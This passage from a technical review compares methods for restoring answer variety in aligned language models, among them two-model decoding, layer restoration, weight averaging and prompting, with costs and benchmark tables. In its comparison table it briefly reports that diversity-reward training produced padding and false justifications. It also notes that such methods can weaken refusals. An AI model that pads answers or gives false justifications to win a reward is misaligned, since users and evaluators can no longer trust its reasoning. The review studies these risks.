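| Confidence and punctuation | 0.495 | 0.452 | 31.3% |
| Another model decides | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.6% |

Random switching matches the best rule on diversity of wording but falls behind on diversity of meaning, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its gains are mostly lexical. It accounted for none of the frontier on semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread. But its average coverage for meaning is higher than that of either simple rule and more than three times the aligned model's 0.128. Much of BACo's benefit on these prompts seems to come from simply mixing the two models, with the best rule adding a smaller improvement.

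That benefit requires the base model. When the researchers applied the best rule to two aligned models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014. This was lower than the 0.200 that a single aligned model reached by varying its temperature, probably because switching between two similar models barely changes the answers, whatever the threshold.

### What people thought of the answers

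Four computer science students rated answers to 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with three answers per method.

| Measure | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse overall | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| More diverse in content | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
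| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

These ratings favour BACo, but the aligned model was not running at its usual settings. Wang and colleagues tuned both systems until their automatic quality scores were about equal. In their printed example, a request for an email inviting a boyfriend to Corfu, the aligned model ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three emails end in gibberish. If gibberish made one set too hard to judge, raters were instructed to call the other set more diverse.

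The study therefore supports the claim that BACo is a better way to add variety than raising the temperature, but it doesn't show that people prefer BACo's answers to those of an aligned model at an ordinary temperature. The raters agreed only modestly about which set was more diverse (Fleiss' kappa was 0.268, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Early stopping and the cost of two models

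Switching between models can leave one of them with text it wouldn't have written and can't continue well. The base model may start repeating itself, and the aligned model may end the answer too soon. One of ten BACo replies to a request for a joke was only "Here's one for ya." The rule about end markers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and higher thresholds make the problem worse.

In one example, BACo used the confidence rule alone to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The story was 146 tokens long at γ = 0, where only the aligned model writes, 85 tokens at γ = 0.3, and 59 at γ = 0.6, where it stopped after a boy appeared with a ball. Software can detect very short answers and regenerate them, which Wang and colleagues expect to add little overhead.

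The base model also contributes more at the start of an answer than later on. This suits a story, which needs a fresh premise and then a consistent plot. It suits a list less well, because the tenth item should vary as much as the first.

Running two models takes more time and memory than running one. On one A100 processor, BACo needed 22.9 seconds per answer and 29.2 GiB of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the aligned model alone. Averaging probabilities took 25.5 seconds and about as much memory as BACo. Prompting for answers one after another in the same conversation took 90.5 seconds per answer. Wang and colleagues had not optimized their software for speed.

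Access to the base model is a harder limit. The confidence rule requires the base model's token probabilities. The content rules need only the words each model would write next, so they could work through a commercial service, but only if the company also offered its base model. BACo also lets a model without safety training write part of every answer.

### Restoring a block of layers

Combining the two models' weights once, before anyone uses the model, avoids having to run both. Selective Layer Restoration (SLR), introduced in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, does this by copying part of the base model into the aligned one. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. The base and aligned models have the same number of layers, so SLR can replace a block of layers in the aligned model with the same block from the base model. The resulting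 model is the same size as the aligned model and runs at the same speed.

Choosing the block is difficult because a 32-layer model has about 500 possible blocks, and testing each one on stories would be slow. SLR uses a much simpler task, with 40 prompts such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]." Each answer is a single token, so the software can read the probabilities directly without sampling. Quality is the total probability of the valid answers, and diversity is the entropy among them.

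If a restored model gives 95% of its probability to the six valid digits and the rest to words such as "Sure", its quality is 0.95. Its diversity is log 6, or about 1.79, if the six digits are equally likely, and 0 if only one of them has any probability. SLR keeps the blocks of layers whose quality is at least 90% of the aligned model's and picks the one with the highest diversity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search took about half an hour on one A100 and selected layers 12 to 17, counting from 0.

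The next table compares the aligned Llama model with SLR and with a weighted average of the base and aligned models' parameters. The researchers used the same random-character task to choose how much weight each model gets in the average. Diversity is mean embedding distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored quality out of 15 for jokes and out of 200 for poems and stories. The last two rows come from 40 questions that each have many correct answers and were each asked 128 times.

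| Measure | Aligned | Weighted average | SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke diversity | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.332 |
| Joke quality | 12.6 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Poem diversity | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.240 |
| Poem quality | 79.0 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Story diversity | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.366 |
| Story quality | 93.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Share of correct answers found | 20.4% | 28.5% | 46.1% |
| Share of replies that were correct | 98.6% | 98.1% | 96.8% |

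SLR's outputs were more diverse than the average's on every measure, usually with similar or better quality. When asked for a US national park, the aligned model named Yellowstone in all eight printed replies, while the SLR model named eight different parks.

The effect of restoring a block of layers depends on its position. Restoring the first six layers barely changed the share of correct answers that the model found, which was 20.1%. Restoring the last six raised that share to 27.4% but reduced the share of replies that were correct to 90.1%.

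SLR also adds to the effect of other methods. At a temperature of 1.5, the aligned model found 32.9% of the correct answers and the SLR model found 61.7%. With verbalized sampling at the normal temperature, they found 36.5% and 64.3%, though 7.6% of the SLR model's answers were wrong.

On math problems, the SLR model's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 15.4% with one attempt, and from 66.3% to 94.7% with 64 attempts. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the test used only problems that the aligned model had failed when it always took the most likely token. Almost any change to the model would raise accuracy on problems selected that way. The weighted average, for example, reached 13.6% with one attempt.

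The paper reports similar results for Gemma and Qwen models, but its Qwen figures contain errors. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the block that SLR selected, layers 12 to 27, is the last 16 layers. The paper also tests a model with the last 16 layers restored. This should be the same model as SLR's, but the paper reports that 69.5% of its replies were correct, compared with 97.8% for SLR. The main table also gives identical diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories.

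### Stacking the lower and upper layers

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, combine the lower layers of the aligned model with the upper layers of the base model. The idea is that lower layers influence wording more and upper layers influence meaning more, so the base model's upper layers should restore variety in meaning. Moving the point where the two models join changes how many layers come from each.

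The experiments tested every dividing point in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarization, stories and dialogue. Almost every combination gave outputs more varied in meaning than the aligned model's. Some combinations also gave more varied wording than either original model.

Sumita and colleagues compared stacking's quality-diversity curves for translation and summarization with those from changing the temperature. They scored each method by an area, like BACo's coverage. With Llama 2 and a meaning-based measure, stacking covered 2.3 to 3.7 times as much area as changing the temperature of either original model. With Qwen2.5, stacking was no better than changing the base model's temperature.

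When the researchers reversed the order and put the base model at the bottom, wording was less varied at most dividing points. The aligned model's lower layers were therefore associated with more varied wording, which only partly fits the researchers' explanation.

The experiments don't show how well a stacked model would work as a chatbot. All the models received plain text without a chat template, and in that setup the aligned Qwen model did worse than its base model at translation and summarization. The researchers also didn't measure the quality of stories or dialogue, where variety is most useful. In SLR's tests on Llama 3.1, restoring the last layers reduced accuracy, which suggests that a stacked model might handle ordinary requests poorly.

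### Averaging the weights

Averaging mixes every layer at once. For each weight in the model, the simplest version computes

merged = (1 − λ) × base + λ × aligned

so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the aligned one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mostly used a variant that follows a curved path between the two sets of weights, and found that the straight path gave similar results. The calculation needs no training and can run without a graphics processor.

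They mainly studied calibration. An aligned model that is too confident in one answer is badly calibrated, and its outputs also lack variety. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, alignment raised the Gemma 3 models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

The table shows Gemma 3 12B's results as λ increased. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on that test, so an error of 0.53 means the two differ by about 53 percentage points. The last two columns cover instruction following and the hardest problems in the MATH set.

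| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.5, the merged model scored higher on MMLU-Pro than either original model and had half the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues suggest this value as a simple default, but it would be a poor choice for a chatbot because the merged model followed instructions only 47.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the aligned model. At λ = 0.9, it followed instructions nearly as well as the aligned model and still had a smaller calibration error.

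On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, some mixtures of the same Gemma models combined high utility with more variety. In a plot of utility against the number of distinct answers, the merged models' curve lay beyond a straight line between the two originals. The best merged model was also better than either original at predicting how groups of people answer survey questions and behave in experiments. It scored 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one.

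Averaging the weights of two working models could easily produce a broken one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the base and aligned models can be averaged because the aligned model started from the base model, and models related in this way often still work when their weights are mixed. They have no formal theory of why some mixtures are more accurate than both originals. Moving the weights past the aligned model, with λ above 1, did break the model, and IFEval accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

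Like SLR and stacking, averaging requires both complete sets of weights, so only the developer can apply it to a closed model.

### Averaging checkpoints from one training run

A developer can also average two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained small Gemma and Qwen models on worked solutions to math problems for ten passes through the data. First-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts peaked early and then fell. Later checkpoints increasingly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem.

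An equal average of the last checkpoint and the one saved after the first training pass almost fully restored performance with many attempts and also raised single-attempt accuracy. The method is a variant of WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original.

Higher temperature doesn't have this double benefit, and a short calculation shows why. Let e be the chance that one attempt at a problem fails. Two independent attempts both fail with probability e², so the average pass@2 over all problems is

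1 − (average e)² − variance of e

If a model fails each of two problems half the time, the variance in failure rate between problems is zero and pass@2 is 75%. If it always solves one and never the other, the average failure rate is still 50%, but the variance is 0.25 and pass@2 is only 50%. Fine-tuning reduces the average failure rate but increases the variance. In Dang and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature reduced the variance but made failures more common, while averaging the checkpoints reduced both the variance and the average failure rate.

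The improvement also helped in choosing one final answer from several attempts. On 500 MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when majority voting or a reward model's ranking was used to pick the answer.

Both checkpoints have already learned to answer questions, so averaging them is less likely to damage instruction following than mixing in the base model. But averaging can't restore variety that the model had lost by the earlier checkpoint. The experiments covered only reasoning, so they don't show whether the method would help with stories or opinions.

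In Dang and colleagues' experiments, starting reinforcement learning with GRPO from the averaged model also gave higher single-attempt accuracy with less data than starting from either the last checkpoint or an earlier, more varied one. They prove, for a simplified case with several equally good strategies, that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty eventually settles on one of them. With the penalty, the strategies keep their original proportions, as the formula for the RLHF optimum also implies. Variety therefore has to be present before reinforcement learning begins.

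## Comparing the remedies and their costs

Training a model to give varied answers has a large one-time cost, while using a special prompt or a second model adds a small cost to every answer. The choice also depends on how much access the user has to the model.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than asking for a list by prompting the model to plan each answer through a series of random choices. For a story, the model first names four things to decide, such as the setting and the narrator. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, software picks one at random, and the model then lists options for the next decision that fit that pick. After a final random pick among complete plans, the model writes the story. This takes about seven model calls per answer. Liu and colleagues instead trained a router, a small classifier that picks which of 18 open models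 should answer a given prompt.

| Family | Access needed | Added training | Added cost per answer | Main evidence | Main observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Sampling settings | None | None | Small gains in many tests | Errors rise quickly |
| List or verbalized prompting | Prompt only | None | Small if users keep every answer, about fivefold if they keep one of five | Many commercial and open models | Weaker long texts, more wrong answers |
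| Random planning (Gacha) | Prompt only | None | About seven calls | One study, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 10% to 36% of chat answers invalid |
| Router | Several models | Small classifier | Two to three times the time | 18 open models | Fewer distinct answers than the best single model |
| Two-model decoding (BACo) | Base model, usually with token probabilities | None | 2.3 times the time, twice the memory | Three datasets, small human study | Answers that stop early or stray |
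| Restored layers, averaged weights | Base and aligned weights | None, but a short search | None | Models of 7 to 12 billion parameters | More wrong answers, weaker instruction following |
| New objectives (SPL, MARA) | Training | Full preference training | None | Models up to 8 billion parameters | SPL less accurate on easy math |
| Rarer training examples (DivPO, ReDiPO) | Training | Answer pools, then DPO | None | Mostly models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Weaker instruction following in some models |
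| Diversity rewards (DARLING, MoDA) | Training | Reinforcement learning | None | Models up to 70 billion parameters | Padding and false justifications |
| Reward models for disagreement | Training, data on raters | New reward model | Small, for user ratings | Mostly accuracy at predicting preferences | More jailbreak errors in some versions |
| Training on distributions | Base weights or pretraining | Fine-tuning or labelled pretraining | None, or a few label tokens | Models up to 14 billion parameters | Weak chat ability after Spectrum Tuning |

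Even temperature isn't always available. Geng and colleagues could not change it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 while the models reasoned before answering.

### A budget for 100 story openings

Suppose a writer wants 100 story openings of 200 tokens each, or about 150 words. Direct prompting takes 100 calls and 20,000 output tokens. Verbalized sampling takes 20 calls if each returns five openings. If the probabilities and formatting add 15 tokens per opening, the total is 21,500 tokens, or 7.5% more. But if the writer keeps just one opening from each call, 100 openings take 100 calls and 107,500 tokens.

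Decoding with two models also produces 20,000 tokens, but in Wang and colleagues' test, BACo took 2.3 times as long per answer as the aligned model alone.

DARLING trains on 10,000 prompts with eight samples each, so it generates 80,000 answers before the writer gets an opening. As a rule of thumb, updating a model on an answer takes about three times as much computation as one pass through the model. The reference model and the reward model each need a pass too. If all the models are the same size and the training answers are as long as the openings, each training answer takes about as much computation as generating six openings, and the whole run takes about as much as generating 480,000.

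The next table uses the cost of one directly prompted opening as its unit. The last column gives the number of openings after which training would have been cheaper.

| Method | Cost of 100 openings | Openings before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 100 | Never |
| Verbalized sampling, all five kept | 107.5 | 6.4 million |
| Two-model decoding | 234 | 360,000 |
| Verbalized sampling, one of five kept | 537.5 | 110,000 |
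| Training, then direct prompting | 480,100 | n/a |

Training makes no financial sense for one writer. A service that writes 100,000 openings a day would recover the cost of training in four days compared with two-model decoding, or in about two months compared with verbalized lists if it could use every opening in them.

For a developer who has both sets of weights, restoring layers with SLR takes far less compute than training. BACo added 13 seconds to each answer on an A100 processor, so after about 140 answers its added time would exceed the half hour that SLR's search takes on the same kind of processor.

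These sums cover only computation and leave out the training prompts, any labelled data, the engineers' time and the runs that fail or serve only to find good settings. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model took 32,000 sampled replies, but comparing five recipes with three runs each took 480,000. A developer also has to repeat the training for each new model, and the training affects every other kind of answer the model gives. The sums also treat all the openings as equally good and equally varied, which they won't be.

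### Why percentage gains can't be ranked

The published gains in diversity measure different things, so the methods can't be ranked by dividing each gain by its cost. Verbalized sampling's gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting is measured in embedding distance. BACo's 21.3% gain is a joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest rival methods. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* reports that SLR raised the share of correct answers found by an average of 169.5%.

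Different metrics can show very different diversity gains for the same set of answers. When SLR restored layers in Llama, the share of correct answers the model found rose by 126%, while the entropy of its correct answers rose by 61%.

The measured difference in diversity between two models also depends on the number of samples. Suppose model A gives any of 5 answers with equal probability, and model B gives any of 20. In five samples, A gives 3.4 different answers on average and B gives 4.5, so B looks 35% more diverse. In 100 samples, A gives 5.0 and B gives 19.9, so B looks almost 300% more diverse.

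Researchers can disagree on whether a method works at all. Prompting reliably raised diversity in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, but they note that a system prompt asking for novelty barely helped in an earlier benchmark, which used a classifier to count distinct answers.

Measures of success on checkable tasks can miss diversity altogether. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares two ways of training a small Qwen model on school math: GRPO and fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. The two methods moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions, a difference that pass@k can't detect. Correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording after GRPO.

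The starting models and the judges also differ between papers. The advantage that Springer and colleagues reported over ordinary SFT halved when they changed the judging model. According to *Forty Shades of Blue*, most evaluations test diversity or quality but not both, so a large gain in one may come with an unmeasured loss in the other.

### Tests under one protocol

Geng and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running several prompting methods on the same models and prompts. They measured diversity with versions of the Vendi score, counting only answers whose quality score was above 95% of the average for direct prompting on the same prompt. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers per prompt. "Passing" is the share of answers that met this quality threshold. Chat and story diversity are calculated differently, so scores are comparable only within a column.

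| Method | Chat diversity | Chat passing | Story diversity | Story passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Random characters in the prompt | 2.89 | 97.7% | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 95.4% | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Random persona | 5.54 | 93.8% | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| List prompting | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Gacha | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |

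Gacha was best at both tasks, but the order of the other methods differed between tasks. List prompting came second on chat but barely beat direct prompting on stories, because four in five of its stories failed the quality standard. The order also depended on the model. With GPT-5.5, verbalized sampling did better than random personas on both tasks.

Gacha's lead over lists shrinks once model calls are counted. Geng and colleagues report that about 55 chat answers from Gacha covered as much variety as 256 from lists. But Gacha makes seven calls per answer, so those 55 answers take 385 calls, while lists of five would supply 256 answers in 52 calls. A fifth of Gacha's chat answers on Claude were invalid. The quality standard excludes such answers from the diversity score, but a user would still see them.

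Gacha may benefit from better models. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, its diversity rose with the models' ability to follow instructions, while the diversity of direct prompting on chat tended to fall. Gacha also kept nearly all its diversity when the models always chose the most likely token, because software makes the random choices.

*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) also found that planning worked well for writing. With GPT-5-mini, a diversity score based on a language model was 4.96 for direct prompting, 8.71 when the model worked from varied outlines, and only 4.69 for verbalized sampling. Quality ratings were nearly the same for all three. Verbalized sampling also had a slightly lower embedding distance than direct prompting, so the choice of measure alone can't explain why it failed here after doing well in its original tests.

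Prompts can also increase variety without changing the substance of the output. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares prompting and training for writing math problems and commenting on essays. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, asking for diversity reduced embedding similarity by 28.0%, but it mostly added vocabulary and hardly changed the mix of teaching methods. SFT reduced similarity by 20.6%, but only 75% of the essay comments it produced met the criteria for accuracy or relevance.

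Kumar and colleagues compared 13 training recipes on requests for personal advice. They sorted replies into five approaches, such as comforting the person, challenging them or giving practical help. The effective number of approaches was 4.08 for people's replies and 2.33 for those of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. Training that model to imitate people's replies raised its number to between 4.08 and 4.40. But the comforting replies often became indulgent and the challenging ones cynical. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they placed each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

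The best recipe used people's replies to guide the model's approach but not its wording. It first trained the model on those of its own replies that came closest to a person's approach, then used GRPO to improve quality. According to AI judges, the model took the appropriate approach 40.7% of the time, up from 23.6%. In a second study, raters expected its replies to help more in the long run than the original model's, and liked both about equally at first reading.

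### Combining methods and choosing between models

The gains from methods that act at different points can add to each other, as they did when *Not All Layers Need Tuning* combined SLR with a higher temperature and with verbalized sampling. The next table compares Llama and Gemma on the paper's 40 questions with many correct answers. "Found" is the share of correct answers that appeared at least once. The table leaves out Qwen because the paper's Qwen figures contain errors.

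| Setting | Llama, found | Llama, wrong replies | Gemma, found | Gemma, wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20.4% | 1.4% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Aligned, temperature 1.5 | 32.9% | 1.8% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Aligned, verbalized sampling | 36.5% | 4.6% | 19.2% | 7.4% |
| SLR | 46.1% | 3.2% | 30.7% | 2.2% |
| SLR, temperature 1.5 | 61.7% | 5.3% | 50.6% | 2.2% |
| SLR, verbalized sampling | 64.3% | 7.6% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

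On Llama, verbalized sampling and a higher temperature increased SLR by about the same amount. On Gemma, a higher temperature increased it far more than verbalized sampling did, with fewer wrong answers and no extra text. Gemma's error rate under verbalized sampling varied widely between questions, so the prompt may have failed almost completely on a few of them. The answers were only a few words long, which favours a high temperature because there are few tokens where it could introduce an error.

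Liu and colleagues' router uses differences between models instead. The best single model scored 23.8% on real user requests, using the measure from their prompting tests, which is the total quality of the distinct answers. Picking the best model for each prompt in hindsight would have scored 33.0%, because no model was best on every prompt. The router scored 26.3%, a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

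That gain came from higher-quality answers. The router averaged 38.1 distinct answers with a quality of 3.6, while the best single model, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, averaged 42.6 with a quality of 3.0. The router was two to three times slower, mainly because it often chose larger models.

The router didn't carry over well to other prompts or instructions. On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, its best single-model version scored 40.7%, compared with 38.6% for the small OLMo model and 47.0% for Qwen3-14B alone. A developer who had tested a few models on those prompts would have done better without the router. The router was trained using models that listed every answer they could. When the models gave one answer per call instead, it scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

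### Refusals, accuracy and consistency

Drawing more answers raises the risk of an unsafe one even if the model doesn't change. If each answer is unsafe with probability ρ, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, as *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. At ρ = 0.1%, a set of 100 answers contains at least one unsafe answer 9.5% of the time. If a diversity method weakened refusals enough to raise ρ to 0.5%, the figure would be 39%.

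Refusals may be especially easy to disrupt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as short formulas that depend little on the details of the request, and argues that models learn them as a special case instead of a broad ability. Rewarding varied answers during training could weaken refusals unless developers exclude harmful requests from the reward.

The few direct tests have mixed results. Verbalized sampling hardly changed refusals, and ReDiPO's models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, but each method's inventors ran the test. The clearest warning is that compliance rose sharply after Diversified DPO in Samuel and colleagues' test, though the training data may have caused the rise.

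Wang and colleagues argue that retraining for diversity can compromise a model's safety, which is one reason they prefer to intervene during decoding. But BACo lets a base model without safety training write part of each answer, so its safety needs testing too. There appear to be no published refusal tests for BACo, SLR, SPL, DARLING, Gacha or the router.

AI judges are a doubtful substitute for people here. In Kumar and colleagues' study, two AI judges rated the best recipe's advice 0.36 points less harmful than the original model's on a 7-point scale, while the 159 human raters rated it 0.21 points more harmful.

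There is more evidence on accuracy and instruction following. Training Olmo to imitate people's advice lowered its score by 23 percentage points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and by 18 on GSM8K, which tests accuracy on math problems. The recipes that used model-written replies changed either score by at most 3 points. The source of the training text affected these scores more than the increase in variety did.

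Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, found that making models more original can make their answers less useful, even without new training data. Their method strengthens the weights that matter for requests such as "Surprise me" but not for ones such as "Be precise". On a test that asks for unrelated words, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, up from the 88th with prompting. Human raters found the models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original but less useful.

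Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out weights that also mattered for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights support both creativity and factual reasoning, though their way of selecting weights may also have caused the drop.

No one seems to have directly tested whether different users get consistent answers. Two people who ask whether the same two medicines are safe together should get the same answer, however varied the model's stories are. The closest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' advice experiments, which measured how often models challenged the person in situations that didn't call for it. The rate was 2.0% for the original model, 6.4% for the best recipe, and 11.5% to 14.5% for the imitation models.
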